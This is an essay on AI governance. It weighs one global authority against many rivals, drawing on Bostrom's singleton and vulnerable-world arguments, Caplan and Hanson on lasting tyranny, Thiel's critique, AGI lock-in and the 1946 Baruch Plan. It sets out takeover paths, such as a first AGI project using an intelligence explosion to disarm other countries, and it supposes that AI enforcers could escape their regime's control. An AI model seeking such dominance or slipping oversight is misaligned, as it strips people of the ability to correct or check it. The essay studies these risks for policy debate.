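# Would a single global regime for AI concentrate power? One authority or many in AI governance

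## One authority or many: what the question means

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether one authority or many should control advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want a single worldwide arrangement, such as an authority with inspectors, a treaty that binds every major power, or a joint project that builds the most capable systems on behalf of many countries. They worry that developers who race each other will neglect safety, and that dangerous systems will spread. Others worry more that a body powerful enough to stop any AI project on Earth might be too powerful for anyone to check. They would prefer several rival centres of power, with the friction that brings.

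The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and what may come after it. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Definitions vary a little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, requires performance at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks.

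The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI takes over the research that improves AI. Researchers call the resulting rapid rise in capability an intelligence explosion. The case for expecting one is based on growth rates. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. This difference has little effect while AI does a small part of the research, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, total research effort grows much faster, and a century's worth of technological progress might take less than ten years. Whoever went through this first might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else.

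American companies lead in AI as of December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best model that anyone can download and run is China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails by about three months according to figures in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

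### Three meanings of "single"

A "single" system can mean one body that makes the rules, one project that builds the most capable AI, or one actor that dominates the world. Each can exist without the other two, but people often switch between these meanings in the middle of an argument, usually from a rule-making body to a world ruler.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight and regulation of an issue. Trade is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, while the environment is covered by hundreds of separate agreements. Yet the WTO owns no ships or factories, its members compete hard with each other, and it is not generally seen as running the world. A similar AI agency could license large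 training runs everywhere while dozens of companies in rival countries kept building models.

A regime is a set of rules and the bodies that make, check and enforce them. Scholars use the term "regime complex" for several regimes that overlap on one subject with no authority above them. Regimes in a complex can undermine one another. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the treaty worked against the aims of other environmental treaties, and it took decades for an amendment to address the conflict. AI governance today resembles environmental governance more than it resembles the WTO. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on a book by Matthijs Maas, describes an emerging structure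 in which actors with different kinds of power and different incentives follow no common plan.

A single project is a different case. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if the West merged its efforts to build AGI. China would still have its own developers, and might well speed up in response. There would be no world rule-maker and, at least at first, no dominant power. But power would concentrate within the West in several ways. The merged project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its malpractice. Customers would lose the rivalry that brings them better AI at lower prices. And the project would grow closer to the American government, which would otherwise divide its attention among a dozen companies.

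The third meaning, one dominant actor, needs neither a treaty nor a merger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country might come to dominate through economic growth alone, without aggression and without breaking any international norm. Suppose that AI and robots can do all the work, so that output buys more labour, which makes more output. A country's growth rate might then rise in proportion to the size of its economy. Output would follow the curve

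Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Take two countries, one of which starts out twice as large as the other. By the time the smaller has grown by two thirds, the larger has grown fivefold, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 6. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 2.

The calculation leaves out trade and imitation, and both weaken it. Countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest combined. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. Imitation is the harder problem for the leader, because rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, hire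 away engineers, or steal a model. The leader would have to make a concerted effort to stop them, and competing AI companies inside the country would undermine that effort, since each would want to sell abroad. So dominance by this route is possible but far from automatic, and it could happen in a country with several AI projects and in a world with no common rules.

A single AGI project could turn into a single world authority. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. The project's governing board would decide whose instructions the AI follows. If an intelligence explosion then took the project to superintelligence before anyone could stop it, the board would control a system able to disarm other countries or keep them from building their own. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast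 the explosion is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage it without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely builder to become a world government, because its own government starts out with far more force and can take it over.

A single dominant actor could also emerge by agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers this possibility alongside outright dominance: major powers might accept stronger global government to manage rapid technological change and prevent a race. The body that makes the rules would then have become the dominant actor. The WTO shows that this need not happen, but it controls nothing that would let it overpower its members. A body that owned the most capable AI might be able to overpower them.

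### What may happen and what should

In a unipolar world, a single actor or authority has decisive control over advanced AI. In a multipolar world, several independent actors have comparable power over it. Most plausible futures lie somewhere between these extremes. Two superpowers with one national project each, for example, would fall between a world government and thirty companies in a dozen countries. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, uses a similar scale, from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. Bostrom's singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, is at the far unipolar end.

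Whether the world will become unipolar is a separate question from whether it should. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, addressed the first in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which modelled two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs the follower copied, invested and caught up. In others the leader put its AI to wider use, which improved the AI and paid for more hardware, until a modest lead became overwhelming. An intelligence explosion was sufficient but not necessary for this result. The model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and that people keep it under control. Its results therefore show what could happen, not how likely it is, and they give no reason to welcome dominance.

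People combine the two questions in different ways. Forethought treats world government by the first AGI project as a real possibility and asks how to make it less dangerous, but doesn't recommend it. It also rejects the claim that Western AGI projects will inevitably merge into one, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that a merger would do more harm than good. Someone can also want a world authority but expect never to see one. It helps to keep the questions separate because people often treat "it will happen anyway" as an argument in favour. Still, someone who would otherwise oppose a shared authority may prefer it if they expect a single actor to dominate without one.

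### Between states and within them

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people or bodies control important decisions and fewer others can check them. AI could cause this "within and between countries". Between countries, the danger is that one state or bloc can dictate to the rest. Within a country, the danger is that a company, a government or a single leader is no longer restrained by the people who used to check it. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse an order or change sides. Machines that do those jobs and obey only the leader would remove that check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that companies gain power through data and computing resources, and states through surveillance and automated administration, with much the same effect on everyone else.

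A treaty can spread power between states while concentrating it within them. Suppose twelve states agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a vote of all twelve. The leading state could act alone before, but now it needs the others. To comply, though, each government has to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and license companies. Decisions that several firms used to make separately, under scrutiny from customers and courts, now pass through one ministry. If that ministry answers only to the head of government, the treaty has left citizens with fewer protections than before.

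The reverse happens too. A country might keep five AI companies competing at home but block exports of chips and models, so that its citizens have plenty of choice while foreigners fall steadily behind.

Checks at one level can sometimes limit power at another. Forethought prefers a project under several governments to a project under one, because if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. This protects the project, but it is less clear that it protects people living under the authoritarian government, since the other governments have votes over the project and not over that country's police.

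### How to compare arrangements

A regime can be "single" in many ways, so calling a proposal that tells us little about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor wide access to AI is automatically safe, because the results depend on accountability, on whether anyone can contest decisions, and on institutional limits. We can assess these with the same few questions for a world atomic authority, a treaty between two superpowers or an agreement among companies.

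A single global authority for AI would have to settle who votes and how much each vote counts, and a vote that is equal by one measure is unequal by another. Forethought calculates that if every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If every person had one vote instead, and digital people ever counted as citizens, a country could multiply its population at will and outvote the rest.

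The deciders' power also depends on the range of activities they control. Cihon and colleagues note that a central body might cover only military uses, only very advanced AI, or only hardware. A body that caps the size of training runs has much less power than one that owns the models. A body's influence may extend beyond its formal limits. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

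A third question is who can inspect, block or replace the decision-makers, and who can leave the arrangement. Leaving is a problem for both sides of the debate, because a rule can't restrain members who are free to leave whenever it hurts them, but members who can never leave are at the mercy of whoever controls the votes. The number of institutions also doesn't settle who has influence over them. Cihon and colleagues observe that a single body gives lobbyists a single target, while having many bodies favours the powerful, who can afford to send delegates to every meeting.

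It also matters whether anyone can undo the arrangement later. Lock-in means that an institution or a set of values has become practically impossible to change. Institutions already resist reform, and negotiators counter this with tools such as clauses that end a treaty on a fixed date or force its members to renegotiate. AI may weaken these tools. A regime could keep copies of a perfectly loyal AI and restore them for ever, or two countries could build machines that enforce a bargain after both have come to regret it, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests. An expiry date does little if the body due to expire controls the only force that could remove it. Forethought has a similar doubt about internal safeguards in a merged project, because they would rest on policy, which leaders can reverse, whereas rival companies limit each other because each has to survive.

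The last question, how concentrated power would be without the arrangement, matters most for a fair comparison. Suppose seven of an authority's ten member governments must agree before anyone may train a very large model. If there are thirty developers and none can overpower the others, the authority concentrates power, because it can forbid what each developer used to decide alone. But if one member country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the same authority spreads power, because that country now needs the agreement of six others.

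Advocates of a world authority like to present dictatorship as the alternative, while opponents like to present a stable balance among many equals. The present is neither. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists concentration among its recurring themes, with a small number of companies and countries controlling most of the computing power, talent and data that frontier AI requires. Critics who count every power of a proposed authority as new concentration overlook that a few companies already hold some of that power.

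The alternative has to be forecast, and a proposal can change it, for example if a Western merger drives China to speed up. Timing also changes it. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gained far more by acting while the gap was small than by trying to stop a leader who was already well ahead. International institutions are rarely quick. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI authority on that schedule might arrive after one power had pulled away.

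## Bostrom's argument that the world will come under one authority

A forecast of how power will be distributed if no one plans a world authority may still predict that one will form. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, or single highest authority. Bostrom thought this more likely true than not. In 2019 he made a different argument, that some inventions may be too dangerous for a divided world to survive. If such inventions exist, that is a reason to build stronger institutions, and someone can accept this argument without the earlier forecast, or the forecast without this argument.

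The single agency at the top of a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has two powers. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations (UN) has neither power, since it can't tax anyone and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can block the use of force.

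A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would each be a singleton. Bostrom also includes some forms without any government. A moral code might require its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had joined and could detect cheating, everyone else would benefit from joining too, and the code might come to direct behaviour worldwide. Or all advanced cultures might come to hold the same values, in which case he would count them as one agency, although nobody could give anyone an order.

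This breadth makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than it sounds. The hypothesis also has no deadline, so someone could accept it and still expect several rival powers to control AI for centuries.

### Why Bostrom expects a singleton

People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international organisations. Bostrom extrapolates this trend towards larger political units to a single authority for the whole world.

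The break-up of empires complicates Bostrom's argument. Qing China governed roughly a third of humanity around 1800, whereas India, the most populous country today, has less than a fifth. The European colonial empires broke up in the decades after 1945, and the Soviet Union split into fifteen states in 1991. The UN, whose founding Bostrom cites as a step towards world government, began with 51 members and now has 193. By the number of sovereign states, the world has become more divided since the UN was founded.

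Over thousands of years the trend does hold. Many thousands of independent bands and chiefdoms have given way to about two hundred states, which cover nearly all the land. But the remaining steps to a single authority may not resemble the early ones. Large states grew partly by conquering small ones. When one came close to dominating Europe, as France did under Napoleon, the others combined against it, and nuclear weapons have since made it close to suicidal to invade a great power. Kings, popes and emperors have wanted to rule the world since ancient times, but arguably no world government has ever existed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). Bostrom could answer that integration now proceeds through trade bodies and alliances rather than conquest. But these lack the two powers in his definition, so their growth is weak evidence that anyone will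 acquire those powers.

Technology might make it possible to bring the world under one authority, which conquest failed to do. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would help a central authority find its opponents, and an agency with a decisive lead in AI could stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom mentions one technology that makes central control harder, cryptography, which lets people communicate without an authority reading their messages. But it offers little protection against cameras that record what people type.

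Competence is a harder obstacle. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, writes that existing forms of government seem to become less competent and accountable as they grow, and he doubts that a world government built from them would last long. He still thinks one is likely eventually, because people are so eager to decide their future together. AI could do administrative work on a scale that no civil service can manage, which might remove the obstacle. Surveillance alone would not, because an authority with complete information can still govern badly.

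Bostrom's third reason is that a singleton could solve problems that rival powers can't. Arms races cost a great deal even when no war follows. Drawing on a model of Hanson's, Bostrom suggests that a race to colonise space might use up resources that everyone would prefer to save. One state or small group might get superintelligence first and take most of the world's wealth, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could share it more equally. Competition might also slowly favour ways of life that nobody would choose, and a singleton could change what competition rewards.

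None of this guarantees a singleton, because creating one is also a coordination problem, and each state would rather the others disarmed first. Bostrom suggests that a catastrophe could speed up the process, and he points out that the League of Nations and the UN both grew out of world wars. But after the Second World War killed tens of millions of people, the victors created an organisation in which each of them could veto action.

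The Cold War is further evidence that states are unlikely to create a singleton by agreement. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and Bostrom estimates in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), that eliminating most of their nuclear weapons could also have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet they disarmed only in part. This supports the view that the world needs stronger governance, but it also makes it less likely that states will agree to it. If a singleton does arise, a decisive lead in technology seems a more likely cause than a treaty.

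### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and we don't know whether the urn contains a black one.

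Nuclear weapons could have been one. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments might have tried to keep the method secret. But if each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing a secret, the chance that it gets out is

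1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches certainty as n grows. With a thousand physicists who each have a half-per-cent chance of talking, it is already above 99%. Governments could then have confiscated the glass and raided people's homes, while cities went on exploding.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death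 of at least 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Weapons as easy to make as the imaginary bomb would require intensive policing. Threats of punishment don't work on people who are ready to die, so the police would have to stop them before they act. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers review what it flags and can send a drone or a response unit. He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its output.

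Domestic policing would not stop states from using a weapon that gives them an overwhelming reason to strike first. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might produce such a weapon. Only a body that can overrule states could reliably prevent its use. Such a body would also be needed to reliably prevent a more severe form of global warming, where each country gains by leaving the sacrifices to others.

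Some threats would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if its constitution protected their privacy. The argument therefore reaches a very strong conclusion, that a world authority would need the power to override a well-run democracy on a question of civil liberties.

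How much policing the hypothesis justifies depends on how many people would use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would, or over 8,000 people worldwide. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. The number matters a great deal for weapons that destroy one city at a time. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity is about 1.2 billion people, so attacks that killed a million people each would have to succeed 1,200 times to reach it. If only one person in a billion were willing, there might be eight such attacks, which would be terrible but would fall far short of the threshold. For a virus that spreads by itself, one willing person would be enough. The hypothesis therefore gives better support to strict control of a few technologies than to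 watching everybody. Bostrom himself suggests partial measures of this kind, such as having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it.

Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball (a technology that by default destroys civilisation) to appear could be too late, because treaties can take decades and the warning might last only days or even hours. He considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since anyone who seized control of the system could use it. One safeguard might be to require the consent of several independent parties before it could operate. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger. He also accepts that one dominant superpower could provide the necessary governance as well as a treaty could,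 so his argument supports strong authority but not specifically a shared or democratic one.

### The case for keeping several powers

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the risk of war between them, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose force as a government governs a larger area, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states with no power to coerce its members.

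Kant lived when orders travelled by horse and ship. A government that can watch a distant province in real time, and act there through machines, needn't lose control of it. That undermines his reason for expecting the despotism to collapse, but not his reasons for fearing it. His league, by contrast, would be too weak to restrain a member tempted to strike first.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, worries that a world despotism would last. In his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then survive for a thousand years or more. He repeated this estimate on the Econlib blog (2008). The chance falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

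Caplan's figures, which he admits involve guesswork, imply that the world government he warns against is fairly unlikely. If a world government brings a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism, and the chance from all causes together is 5%, then a world government can be at most 20% likely in that period (0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2). This doesn't strictly contradict Bostrom's forecast, because Bostrom sets no time limit and counts many things besides governments as a single authority.

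The difference between 0.1% and 25% comes from Caplan's view of how tyrannies end. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical successors took over. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which summarises his account, adds comparison with freer states. Caplan explained in extracts on Econlib (2005) that rival countries demoralise a totalitarian regime just by existing, because its citizens and officials can see that people live better elsewhere. The regime can isolate itself, but then it falls behind in technology and wealth. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals.

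Bostrom concedes most of this. He notes that a badly run state may lose ground to its competitors, that its people may emigrate, and that flourishing neighbours may inspire reform, whereas a bad singleton would face none of these checks.

Rival states don't reliably end tyrannies, though, and can also help create or sustain them. The First World War helped bring the Bolsheviks to power, and a government surrounded by enemies has a ready excuse for arresting dissidents. North Korea's regime has survived two changes of leader with a rich democracy just across the border. But Caplan's argument requires only that rivals sometimes end tyrannies, and that a world tyranny would have no rivals to end it.

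Emigration matters under ordinary bad governments too. Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports globalisation, argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't escape them by emigrating. He also expects voters to understand its decisions even less well than they understand national politics. A federal world government whose provinces had different policies would give people somewhere to move, but only while the central government allowed those differences.

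Hanson worries less about cruelty than about decline. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which citizens choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He hopes it will prove far more competent than existing governments, but that competence also worries him. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased. It prevents any rival from arising while humanity shrinks comfortably towards extinction. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak government has left room for competition between societies, which has driven cultures to adapt, and that strong government could keep a harmful custom alive much longer.

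Hanson uses "adaptive" in its biological sense, which many people wouldn't accept as a measure of a good society, since societies have often spread by conquest. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressures to push in desirable directions, and counts this in favour of a singleton, which could restrain them. The two mostly agree about what a singleton could do, but disagree about whether its mistakes would be worse than the results of unguided competition.

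### Thiel on the fear of AI

The investor Peter Thiel argues that fear of catastrophe could itself create a world state. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he put this in religious terms, describing the Antichrist as the ruler, or the system, of a one-world state. Two stories from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, portray such a ruler but don't convincingly explain why the world submits to him. Thiel says the Antichrist would win power by talking about Armageddon all the time. People wouldn't accept a global surveillance state for its own sake, but they might if they thought the alternative was extinction.

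Thiel applied this to Bostrom's paper and to AI. He said that an authority would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from programming dangerous AI. Nothing outside that authority could check its power, he argued, and life under it would be like East Germany with no escape. He has since repeated the argument in lectures. Deseret News (2025) quotes him as saying that one-world governance is people's default political solution to existential risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel regards AI safety researchers as unwitting helpers of the Antichrist because they call for the treaties and moratoriums that a future ruler would need.

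Thiel is right that fear can make people accept surveillance. Bostrom also predicts that the public would probably support his Panopticon after the loss of a few great cities. But fear doesn't always lead to a world state. Campaigners warned of "one world or none" in 1946, and the world stayed divided. The claim about keystrokes is also too strong for today's frontier AI. Training the most capable models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and inspectors could watch those without watching everyone's laptop. The keystroke claim would become more plausible if dangerous AI became cheap enough to train at home.

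Thiel also argues that people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because almost nobody worries about a world state. That neglect is a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Thiel grants that AI and other technologies are dangerous, and he wants a way to avoid both catastrophe and world government. His advice is mainly to think hard and to have sceptics negotiate any international agreement.

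Lichtenberg finds the theory suspiciously convenient. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a surveillance and data-analysis company that benefits from light regulation, and his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Lichtenberg's better objection is that the theory prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the design of a rule in good faith with someone who thinks the rule serves the Antichrist.

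Thiel's published essays, written with Sam Wolfe, contain less about regulation than this coverage suggests. *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only in a list of dangers that young people fear. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, also in First Things, the Antichrist's power comes from technology. The essay interprets Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story about an island with a secretive research institute, as leading up to a global technocratic empire. The institute has planes, submarines and weapons that no other country can match. That lead is much closer to a decisive strategic advantage than to a treaty, and it gives people a reason to fear whoever builds the most capable AI as well as whoever regulates it.

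### How AI could make a regime permanent

Caplan considered regimes that might last a thousand years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that with AGI an institution could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for much longer. Their argument is about what is possible, and the mechanisms they describe are fairly concrete.

An institution that wants to keep its values has to preserve a record of them. Digital storage makes this easy. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of a file and regularly corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place between checks, the chance that two copies have errors there is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce that chance further.

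No written constitution covers every case, so a record also needs interpretation, and human judges gradually change what a text means. A regime with AGI could store a whole AI system that understood and shared the founders' values, then run a fresh copy and consult it whenever a hard case came up.

Enforcement would no longer depend on soldiers and officials, because AGI systems could do their jobs. The regime could test these systems in thousands of simulated situations, have them supervise one another, and replace any that drifted with a copy of the original. The Soviet and Chinese regimes became milder after Stalin and Mao died, but an AI doesn't grow old. If it governed, or faithfully carried out a dead ruler's wishes, there would be no succession crisis and no milder heir.

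Outside rivals could still defeat such a regime, so Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. However, under Riedel's definition, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, an AGI singleton locks in its values only if they are stable over time, which would exclude a world republic that changed course after every election.

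The argument assumes that developers can give an AGI the goals they choose and make it keep them. In 2026 they can't do this reliably. If they never learn how, a regime that tried to make itself permanent might lose control of its AI enforcers, and whatever lasted might reflect values that nobody had chosen.

### Whether a singleton could be limited

Defenders of a singleton can answer that it needn't resemble a totalitarian state. Bostrom says it could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could elect its decision-makers. It might deliberately keep different kinds of society in different regions, which would preserve some of the experiments that Hanson values. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily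 life. A constitution could restrict it to those tasks.

This reply assumes that whoever creates the singleton wants limits, or has to accept them. States that negotiate as equals can insist on a constitution, but a country or company that has already won an AI race has nobody to bargain with. The second route to a singleton looks more likely.

The limits also have to hold afterwards. By definition, a singleton can defeat any internal threat to its supremacy, so it is hard to see how a court could restrain it. The best answer is to divide the agency itself. For example, an assembly and a court might both have to approve any use of force, so that supremacy belonged to the constitution as a whole and not to any one office. Bostrom's proposal to require several parties' consent before a surveillance system operates has the same structure.

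In existing democracies, though, this division works partly because soldiers and officials may refuse an illegal order. If machines enforced the law, they would have to obey the constitution even when the person in charge ordered them to violate it, and citizens would need some way to confirm that they did. A limited singleton therefore depends on much the same technical ability as a permanent tyranny, since anyone who can build machines that reliably obey a constitution can probably also build machines that reliably obey a ruler.

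A constitution for the whole world would also need rules for amendment. If three quarters of the regions could change it, they could strip the remaining quarter of its protections, and people there would have no other country to turn to. A ban on amendments would preserve the founders' mistakes for as long as the machines enforcing them lasted. The American constitution shielded a few provisions from amendment until 1808, including one that protected the import of slaves.

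## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a world authority for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed to the UN a world authority that would control every dangerous use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, refused. This is the closest governments have come to putting a dangerous technology under one body. The negotiators had to settle questions that Bostrom's singleton leaves open, such as who votes, who may punish, and when the strongest member gives up its advantage.

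The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal to bring to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the consultants. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives. They finished in less than eight weeks, and their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

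### Why the consultants wanted ownership

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded unanimously that banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves mostly the same steps as making explosives for bombs. If countries could own mines and reactors and promised only not to build bombs, an inspector who found a plant making plutonium would still have to work out what the plutonium was for. Every country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

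Inspection also looked impractical. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments. Scientists good enough to catch a clever evasion wouldn't want to spend their careers on inspection. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

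The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own the mines and run the dangerous plants. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine for any reason, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what it was for. This seemed feasible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and experts at the time believed that rich deposits were rare. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that it could recognise new dangers.

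The consultants worried about concentrating too much in one body, so they wanted to leave all safe activities to countries and companies. Universities could run small reactors under licence. Countries could eventually run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority, which would first "denature" it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, note that such denaturing isn't technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. The line between safe and dangerous activities therefore depended partly on this false belief.

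The Authority would have had no army capable of defending its plants. For protection, it would have spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs. If the arrangement collapsed, the world would have fallen back to a rough balance between rival states. This is a good answer to the fear that nobody could ever undo a world authority, because the Authority, unlike Bostrom's singleton, couldn't have stopped a large member from taking over the local plant.

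### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a history written for Congress, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he kept the proposal for an Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and the power to license the rest. For mines, he replaced ownership with "dominion", a vaguer word. Mining executives had lobbied him, and one of his advisers thought international ownership would violate the rights of private enterprise.

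Baruch's main addition was a demand for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto such penalties. Baruch proposed to remove the veto for atomic violations. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

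Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed this. They saw their plan as a warning system that would give other countries about a year to respond as they chose before a violator had enough bombs to be a serious threat. Punishing a great power would mean war, and changing the voting rules would not make that war easier to fight. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the veto "probably strategically worthless" for the same reason. Baruch's position also reversed his country's earlier one. Wu recounts that the United States had supported the veto when the Charter was drafted because it refused to let other governments order American forces into battle. Time's report from that month, *Faces to the Sun*, describes delegates applauding Baruch's speech and then privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

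### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree not to make or use atomic weapons. They would then destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time. One committee would work out how to share scientific knowledge, and another how to make sure countries complied. The veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it alone would have had to destroy them, before any inspection system existed.

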